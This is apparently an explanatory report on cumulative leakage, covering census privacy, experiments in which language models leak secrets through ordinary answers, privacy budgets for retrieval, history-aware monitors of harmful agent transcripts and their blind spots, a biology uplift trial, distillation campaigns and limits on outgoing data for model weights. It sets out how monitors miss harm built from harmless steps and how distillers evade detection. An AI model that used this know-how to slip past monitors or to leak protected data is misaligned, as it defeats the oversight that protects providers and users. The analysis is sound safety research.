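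Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on suppression and will hardly change. The Bureau is still looking for an alternative to noise for County Business Patterns, the series behind the brewery example. Its statistics on jobs and employers, which use state unemployment insurance records, will keep their noise for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it. Officials say the order won't end any series but accept that some will lose detail.

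The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and, according to Hart, to use the public's comments in decisions in 2028. As of December 2026, it had not announced what will replace formal privacy accounting as the way to measure risk across many coarsened tables. Jarosz and colleagues report that the demonstration data will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, which may help outsiders judge the risk themselves. Researchers can try to reconstruct the simulated records from the protected tables and count how many they got right.

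## Experiments on language models: traces in ordinary answers, and measures of the total

Researchers can test a language model much as outsiders will be able to test the simulated census. They choose a secret, give it to the model and count how often a reader recovers it from the answers.

### Secret words in stories

For their test of secret words in stories, Holtzman and West used 15 words, from "violin" and "cactus" to "justice" and "Tuesday". Each model wrote a story of about 450 words for each word, with instructions to keep the word secret. A stricter version also told the model to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The model then guessed which of two of its own stories went with a given word. The table shows how often it guessed correctly.

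| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, but a score far below that also reveals the secret. Under the stricter instructions, most models wrote stories so remote from the secret that the guesser usually guessed wrong. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. The guesser was right for only 9 per cent of GPT-5.4's stories, so anyone who reversed its guesses would be right 91 per cent of the time.

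Scores near 50 per cent are harder to interpret. Each model's roughly 420 comparisons reuse the same 15 stories, so they provide much less evidence than 420 separate stories would. GPT-5.4's 42 per cent is an average over words the guesser always got right, such as "entropy", and words it never got right, such as "bracket". Another 15 words might give a different average. The scores near 80 per cent are more convincing, because the same models also leaked words from two other lists. The leak was weaker for nouns picked at random, at 60 to 70 per cent for the top four models in the table.

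Larger models leaked more. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, but the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to about 83 per cent at 12 billion and hardly changed at 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of their instructions better and write more varied stories, so the secret can influence more choices.

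Short jokes showed no leakage, with scores between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and one about a library for the other four. If it always chose the same joke for the same secret, though, an outsider who had learned which secrets went with which joke would gain about 0.8 of the 3.9 bits needed to identify the secret. A guesser looking for a connection in meaning between the joke and the secret would miss this.

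Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word. For Llama 4, this lowered the score for the real secret to 51 per cent, while the decoy leaked at 71 per cent. The scores for Opus and DeepSeek fell by 16 to 19 points, to around 60 per cent, but the decoy barely helped with Sonnet. An operator could use a decoy to make each answer less revealing, but an outsider with many answers may need only a small advantage in each.

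### Numbers that a model avoids

Fairoze and colleagues looked in models' answers for traces of a secret number that were unrelated to the answers' meaning. Many of their requests were for lists of random numbers. They trained a decoder for each of the eight models, using answers that model had given while holding known secrets.

The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82 per cent of Opus's four-digit secrets and 44 per cent of Gemini's, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000. With eight-digit secrets, they got 41 per cent of Gemini's individual digits right, against 10 per cent by chance. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage for secrets of four digits or more.

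These are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder. In the two-digit tests, every secret was also in the decoder's training data. That is realistic for a short code, because an outsider can train on all 100 possibilities, but it makes the perfect score less impressive. Fairoze and colleagues ran another test in which the instructions also contained other numbers and the training data left out the secrets to be recovered. Recovery fell to 54 per cent for Gemini and 38 per cent for Opus, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. The decoders recovered the other numbers no more often than chance.

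The likely reason is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. Suppose a model holds one of 100 two-digit numbers and fills its lists by choosing at random from the other 99. A list of 25 numbers is harmless, since it rules out at most 25 candidates. After ten lists, typically only about eight wrong candidates remain. After twenty, usually none do, so the one number still missing is the secret. Real models don't choose evenly, and some only partly avoid the secret, but Fairoze and colleagues found that models that avoided it more tended to leak more.

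Stricter instructions may therefore make the leak worse. The decoder got 64 per cent of Opus's digits right when a long confidentiality policy protected the number, but did no better than chance when a single line asked Opus to keep it private. Part of this difference may come from the decoder, which Fairoze and colleagues had trained on a third wording and did not retrain. But they also measured avoidance directly, and Opus avoided the number very little under casual instructions. Gemini avoided the number almost completely under every wording and leaked about equally under each.

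Answers to requests for numbers leaked the most, and answers to open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But a single-digit secret left traces even in ordinary conversation. Fairoze and colleagues gave the models 178 requests from real users' chats and deleted every digit from the answers, so a filter searching for the secret would have found nothing to remove. A decoder working from a numerical summary of each text's content still identified Opus's secret digit 61 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. For GPT-5.4, answer length alone was enough to identify the digit 41 per cent of the time.

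They also tested whether the decoder could tell if each of 15 facts from a single user's profile had been in Opus's context when it wrote something routine, such as a work email. The decoder flagged 64 per cent of the facts that were present and 32 per cent of those that were absent. A second model that looked for explicit mentions flagged only 8 per cent of the facts present and 2.4 per cent of those absent. At that same false-alarm rate, the decoder found 14 per cent of the facts present, so one email reveals only a little more than it explicitly mentions. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an outsider who actively manipulates an AI assistant can obtain complete US Social Security numbers.

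### How a small advantage grows

Suppose a model holds one of two possible secrets and writes many stories. An outsider guesses the secret from each story separately and accepts the majority verdict. If the guesses are independent, the majority is right this often:

| Accuracy per story | 5 stories | 25 stories | 101 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 79% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

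The second row is roughly what remained for Opus and DeepSeek after the decoy. When the advantage over chance is halved, the outsider needs about four times as many stories for the same confidence. An outsider who is right about each story 55 per cent of the time needs about 400 stories to be 98 per cent sure. Measures that weaken the trace in each answer therefore delay the outsider, and the length of the delay depends on how many answers the outsider can get.

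Independence matters a great deal here. If the correctness of any two guesses has a correlation of ρ, then n guesses are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 101 stories are worth about nine, and the majority in the first row is right about 62 per cent of the time instead of 84. Even an unlimited number of stories would be worth only ten. A model that repeats one stock joke is an extreme case, since the second copy adds nothing to the first.

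An average accuracy over many secrets can also mislead. Suppose a guesser is right 75 per cent of the time. If it has that accuracy for every secret, a few dozen stories will make an outsider almost certain of any one of them. But if it is always right for half the secrets and no better than chance for the rest, more stories won't raise the average above 75 per cent. GPT-5.4's results for "entropy" and "bracket" suggest that some secrets are much easier to read than others. Holtzman and West's guesser compared only two stories at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly accuracy would grow for a given secret. To estimate cumulative leakage, a test would have to collect many answers for each secret and report the results for each one separately.

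Dependence between answers can also make them more revealing together than apart. When told to avoid all associations with its secret word, Sonnet wrote about a lighthouse for at least 10 of the 15 secrets, including "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The hospital story alone points to no particular word, but a reader who knows Sonnet's habit will notice that the lighthouse is missing. An operator therefore can't assume that correlation between answers will slow an outsider down.

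### A budget for each document

Some systems keep a provable limit on total leakage. Many organisations connect a language model to a private archive, from which it retrieves relevant documents before it answers. Several designs make a single answer differentially private, but *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) points out that limiting the privacy loss from one answer doesn't limit the total from many. If each answer has a privacy loss (ε) of 10, adding up the losses from 100 answers gives a total of 1,000, which offers practically no protection.

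Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, kept the total for 100 questions at 10. Their method is a privacy filter for each document, and a document pays only when the system uses it:

1. Every document starts with the same budget. In the main tests, this was enough for one use at ε = 10.
2. When a question arrives, the system scores each document's relevance. It ignores documents below a fixed threshold and those that have used up their budgets.
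3. It charges every document that remains.
4. It passes the most relevant of these, 30 to 50 in the tests, to a procedure that writes a private answer.

The last step works by voting. The system divides the documents into groups, and the model proposes the next word once for each group and once without any documents. The system then tests, with some noise added, whether enough groups agree with the proposal made without documents. If they do, it uses that word. Otherwise it picks a word at random, strongly favouring those with the most votes. One document can change only one vote, so its effect on the answer is small.

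The fixed threshold makes the accounting valid because whether a document incurs a loss depends only on its own relevance and past use. If the system instead assigned losses to the 50 most relevant documents, removing one would bring in another, and each document's loss would depend on the rest of the archive.

On questions from two standard trivia collections, the private system with a total ε of 10 usually did better than the same model without documents. When each answer was protected separately and the privacy losses were added up, similar accuracy required a total ε above 1,000. The private system also did better than the model without documents on medical questions, which it answered using an archive of about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

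It worked less well when the questions overlapped. On the two trivia collections, 79 and 72 per cent of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. On chains of related questions, only 18 per cent were, because earlier questions had used up the best documents. A second version, which uses a little of the budget to choose a threshold for each question, raised these figures to 93, 95 and 41 per cent. Allowing each document five uses also helped, but it multiplied the total ε by five. If someone asks the same question repeatedly, only the first answer gets the best documents, but the system could reuse that answer without increasing ε.

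Each document has a single budget shared by everyone who asks questions. Colluding users therefore gain nothing beyond the stated total, and the operator doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. However, the budget also limits the supply of answers. If each question used 50 new documents, 4,000 questions would exhaust the medical archive, and documents on common complaints would run out much sooner. After that, the model would have to answer from its general knowledge. A later study, *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026), tries to conserve the budget by using it only when an answer needs private data. It also records cases in which the budget for a single question ran out and the system failed to produce an answer.

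In theory, an ε of 10 gives a yes/no fact almost no protection. Wu and colleagues tested this in practice by having an outsider ask 30 questions about a particular medical conversation to find out whether it was in the archive. Without protection, the outsider scored a conversation in the archive above one outside it about 60 per cent of the time. With protection, this fell to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The result is encouraging, but it is only modest evidence of safety because the attack was not very effective even without protection.

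The guarantee also covers one document at a time, so it is weaker for a patient with several conversations in the archive. Zhang warns that the same ε can mean different things in different systems, depending on what unit the guarantee protects, how many questions it covers and which outputs an outsider can see.

The method suits questions that many documents help to answer. It would be useless for looking up a particular contract, and it would not withhold a dangerous procedure described in 50 documents, because that procedure would still win the vote.

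### What a longer history adds

Without a provable budget, an operator has to rely on monitors that estimate whether a series of exchanges is heading towards harm. Pramod and colleagues tested several on 582 transcripts in which an AI agent pursues a harmful goal over three to thirteen requests, and on 583 harmless ones. Each monitor read the transcript as it unfolded and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, with the threshold set so that it flagged at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. The last column counts transcripts first flagged between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

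| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| All requests so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole history | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 93% | 50% |

Access to history cuts the share of missed transcripts from 22 per cent to between 4 and 7. But the monitor that saw one message at a time (first row) did surprisingly well. If every step had been harmless on its own, it should have done little better than chance. Many of these transcripts evidently contain a step that looks bad by itself, and in some the agent does something harmful well before the final request. The test therefore doesn't show how well monitors with access to history would detect harm made up entirely of harmless steps, which is the case that matters most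 for cumulative leakage.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, which is better than late because an early flag on a harmful transcript still prevents the leak. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that most responded to preparatory steps, though in one case nothing harmful had yet appeared. The timing scores therefore look too harsh for an operator whose main concern is total leakage. But they are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Setting it beforehand lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average.

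The monitors were poor at recognising refusals. In some transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did no harm. Most of the models tested as monitors still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these transcripts when they judged the agent's actions. An operator who measured leakage by counting flags would therefore include many requests that the agent had refused.

One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and the test did not include people who adapted their behaviour to a particular monitor. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score is little evidence of resistance to a deliberate adversary.

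### When misuse is rare

About half of the transcripts in that comparison were harmful. If a monitor catches 94 per cent of them and flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, about nine in ten of its flags are correct. On a real service, where almost everyone is honest, nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is part of a harmful project. That gives 100 harmful conversations, of which the monitor catches 94. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 999,900. In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

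rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The next table shows what happens if the operator can reduce false alarms while still catching 94 per cent of the harmful conversations. This assumption is optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally misses more harmful conversations.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
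| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48% |

Even if only one in a thousand harmless conversations were flagged by mistake, more than nine in ten flags would be on innocent people. An operator could reasonably use such a flag to decide what to examine next, but not to close an account.

Long histories make this harder, because errors accumulate along with evidence. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent, an honest user with 100 conversations has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. Waiting for several flags would help if errors were independent, but the same virologist or security tester is likely to trigger the monitor repeatedly. Isak and Dressman's count of components has a similar weakness, because a component credited by mistake stays on the record.

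Linking accounts adds to a monitor's evidence, but if the service links two strangers by mistake, each inherits the other's flags.

### Eight weeks of help in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure leaked know-how is to give people a model and see what they can do afterwards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of making a virus.

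This design measures the total directly, without scoring individual answers. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the trial. The internet group is the right baseline because it shows what people could have learned without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the trial measures the help that those classifiers would have to block.

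The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

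Other measures lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent.
- An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.
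- When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The step-by-step results may be the most useful for measuring cumulative leakage, because a person who gets halfway through a procedure has gained something, even though they count as a failure in the main outcome. But the trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so these results don't show that anyone could have set up a laboratory and completed the whole process alone.

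Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that heavier use of the models led to more success at growing cells. This result is very uncertain, and participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The number of answers someone has received is therefore a poor measure of the know-how they have gained.

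The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence even about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

There are stronger reasons not to apply the result to later models. Much of the difficulty came from faults that developers can fix. In the DNA task, for example, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer such errors. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, and tools that automate laboratory work could replace some of the manual skill participants lacked. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.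 The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists who need help with only one step, and one good answer might help them more than 850 answers helped a beginner.

Trials like this are too slow to keep up with new model releases. This one ended on 22 August 2025, 15 days after participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and four days after they got access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The results came out six months later, in February 2026.

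## Records from deployed AI services: distillation, linked accounts and limits on outgoing data

In 2026 AI companies reported single campaigns of more than 10 million prompts aimed at training rival models, compared with about 65,000 prompts from all 77 people who used AI in the laboratory trial. This practice, called distillation, is the clearest known case of capability leaving a restricted service through ordinary answers. The rival model can learn from correct, harmless answers that any customer would get, which a filter for dangerous content is not designed to block.

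### What the companies reported

Within two weeks in February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described distillation of their models. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

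A bigger case followed in June. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps).

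Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accused DeepSeek of extracting results from US models and said it had detected new, disguised methods of doing so. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs query a model.

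| Suspected operator | Model queried | Exchanges | What the operator wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, replies acceptable to Chinese censors |
| Moonshot | Claude | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Claude | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Claude | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
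| Not named | Gemini | over 100,000 | Reasoning in languages other than English |

In one prompt that Anthropic quotes as typical, the sender tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send a prompt like this. Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

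Other clues came mostly from outside the text of the conversations. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A monitor that reads only conversations would miss most of these clues, no matter how many past conversations it could read.

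Counting each account's exchanges wouldn't have helped much either. The Alibaba figures work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, while the novices in the laboratory trial averaged 23. Some accounts may have been much busier than the average, but if an operator spreads the work evenly, a daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop ordinary customers. The provider has to add up exchanges across accounts, so it must know which accounts belong together.

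### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies in the table. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

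The details are less solid than that phrase suggests. The agencies list twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used those three to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may mean later updates that kept the same names, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. The list is better evidence that DeepSeek queried these models than of what each query contributed.

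The agencies recommend that providers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Google already has defences that can make a student model perform worse, and Anthropic is developing some. Altering an answer has one advantage over refusing, since the operator can learn from a refusal which account the provider has caught. But the agencies also say that distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such defences.

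The larger problem is that honest customers get worse answers and never learn why. When misuse is rare, most of the people a monitor flags are innocent, and they cannot appeal a penalty they don't know about. Silently degrading answers seems defensible only where the evidence is strong, such as shared payment details combined with coordinated traffic.

### How much did the students learn?

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, makes a similar defence in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation'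 claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) and calls the accusations an attempt to hold China back. They are right that the technique is standard. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

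Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own publications, which gave Reuters evidence that it is common without relying on the AI companies. In November 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote that it had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The group also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, which examined more than 80 papers and patents and found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents show only what researchers chose to publish, so they can't establish how much distillation contributed to the leading commercial models.

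Researchers can measure the gain in an experiment by testing the student model before and after training. In *s1*, a 2025 paper, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Gemini. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. A thousand answers can hardly have taught it that much new mathematics. They probably taught it to use what it already knew, much as adjusting 13 numbers did for the model that Morris and colleagues trained. How much an answer helps a student therefore depends heavily on what the student already knows. The 28.8 million exchanges might have transferred a great deal, or mostly repeated what the first few thousand had taught.

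The companies' reports give no comparable before-and-after figure. Only the accused companies could produce one, by training a commercial model twice, once with the collected answers and once without. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role across China's AI sector either. A White House memo of April 2026, described by ASIS International, said only that the resulting products could appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks, so even the US government allows that the scores may overstate what the student models gained. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports export controls on China. That is a reason to be cautious about its interpretation, but only a weak reason to doubt its counts.

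The counts are lower limits. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that in September Anthropic published 154 pages on seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure for an Alibaba operation was by then 151 million exchanges. That is five times the number in the June letter. The later figure may cover a longer period or more accounts, but either way the June letter described only part of the activity.

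Some distillation leaves little or no evidence in a provider's records. Volume and repetition exposed the known campaigns, but an experiment like *s1* needs only 1,000 answers, which one account could collect in under six weeks at 26 a day. ClawBeat also mentions laboratories that bought transcripts from resellers. If the original users were honest, their accounts would look normal, because the transcripts were pooled after the exchanges were over. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download, and running that model on one's own computer leaves no record with OpenAI.

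### What providers keep

Linking accounts takes records of who paid, from which address, when and for what, but any of these can mislead. The September campaigns used stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, so the payment details belonged to victims, and the exchanges a distiller makes with a stolen key appear in an honest customer's history. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A provider will overstate what any single party holds if it treats everything from such a reseller as one outsider's set of answers, but it will miss the campaign if it treats every account separately.

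Records also expire. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI kept the text of API exchanges for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. That year, Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for five years if they let it train on them, and for 30 days if they didn't. When its classifiers flagged a chat as breaking the rules, it could keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

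The outsider can keep copies of the exchanges after the provider's logs expire. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so a provider that kept logs for 30 days and noticed the campaign on its last day would already have lost the logs from the first 15. Slower leakage is even harder to detect, because a monitor with only a month of logs may never have access to more than a small part of the exchanges at once.

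Both companies also offered some business customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store the text once it has answered. A per-exchange filter still works for these customers because it runs before the answer goes out, but a history-aware monitor has no past conversations to compare. Anthropic's terms let it keep the classifiers' results, but those results are little help in detecting a series of exchanges that each looked harmless. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, and they also handle some of the most sensitive material.

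One compromise is to keep a running total and delete the text. Isak and Dressman's monitor, for example, needs only a list of the components a user has obtained so far, which takes up a few bytes and reveals much less about the user than their conversations would. But without the text, the provider can't recheck old conversations if experts later identify a new route to the same harm, and a user can't use them to dispute the total.

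### Monitoring and private conversations

People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and divorces. A monitor is better at detecting cumulative leakage if it keeps records for a long time, links accounts and verifies identities, but these features also give it a detailed file on each customer. Most customers will never do anything the monitor is designed to detect.

A provider can't fully control who uses such a file. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the requirement lasted until late September. A court could issue the same kind of order for a store of conversations built for monitoring, and thieves could steal it.

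Anthropic's September findings involved people who had not chosen to use Claude. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over this, The Information reports. Anthropic could describe the diverted data because it had records of the traffic. Those records helped to uncover the campaign, but they also gave a foreign company strangers' sensitive data.

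Monitoring can be less intrusive than this. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations without identifying details and groups similar conversations together. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. They used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the pattern across accounts had. The minimum size is the same safeguard the salary office used, but it can also hide misuse. Twenty thousand similar requests form a conspicuous group, while thirty dissimilar questions from one person assembling a harmful project may not form a group at all. Tools like this are therefore better at detecting distillation than the slow collection of dangerous know-how.

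An outsider can also split the questions between two companies' models, so that neither company's total is right. For this reason, the agencies want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which could help others recognise the same network of accounts without reading anyone's conversations. But indicators can't show what the outsider could learn from the combined answers. Working that out would require the content from every company, and few customers would agree to such an archive.

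### Limits on outgoing data

A provider can protect a model's weights without most of this information about users, because it can limit the number of bytes that leave its systems. Anthropic described such a limit in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections alongside the model Claude Opus 4. The limit restricts how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold the weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed.

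Size makes this possible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte a day, sending out the whole file would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A written method of 300 words takes up about 2 kilobytes. The table compares several secrets at the same rate, assuming the distilled answers average 1,000 words.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
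|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 2,000 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 500 days |
| 28.8 million answers | 192 gigabytes | 192 days |
| 5,000 answers | 33 megabytes | 48 minutes |
| One 300-word method | 2 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds |

Compression already cuts the protection to a quarter, though it lowers the model's quality somewhat. No workable limit can protect the items in the lower rows. To keep back a single 300-word method, the provider would have to cap total output below 2 kilobytes permanently, which would make the model unusable. At 1 gigabyte a day, 500,000 such methods could leave daily.

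The third row shows that distillation on the scale of the Alibaba campaign involves about a tenth as much data as the weights. Its operators would have exceeded a 1-gigabyte daily limit by a factor of four, because they collected the data in only 45 days. But ordinary use would also exceed that limit. If a million customers each receive 2,000 words a day, the answers alone come to 13 gigabytes a day. A public service therefore has to separate answers from other outgoing data, strictly limit the other data, and find another safeguard for the answers.

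Rinberg and colleagues' test, which re-runs the model, is one such check. If it limited a thief to 0.5 per cent of those 13 gigabytes, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about 82 years instead of 150 days. The test does not stop distillation, because a distiller wants the answers the model should have given.

Export law also treats a model's weights differently from its answers. US controls cover chips and can cover software, but Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Fortune (2026) that "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". To limit distillation, a government would need rules about who may query a model.

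### One model for two groups of users

AI companies already apply such rules themselves in the form of vetted access. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

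This eases the trade-off that Glukhov and colleagues proved for honest users whose questions overlap with forbidden ones. A virologist whom Fable would refuse too often can apply for Mythos, so the public version can be stricter. Vetting also limits how many people can ask the most sensitive questions and identifies each organisation to the provider, which makes collusion through invented accounts much harder. A provider can also reasonably make long retention a condition of access for a few hundred organisations, though it could hardly require this of everyone.

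It sets no limit on how much an approved organisation can learn. Once a laboratory has access to Mythos, the total depends on what its staff ask, and the provider trusts them to use the answers properly and keep them safe. Suppose 200 organisations have access, each with 50 users, and each user has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of passing on dangerous answers or losing a password to someone who would. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63 per cent. The census's research data centres face the same risk from their sworn researchers, but a reviewer sees each result before it leaves the building, whereas a company that has bought access to a model usually has the answer on its own computers within seconds.

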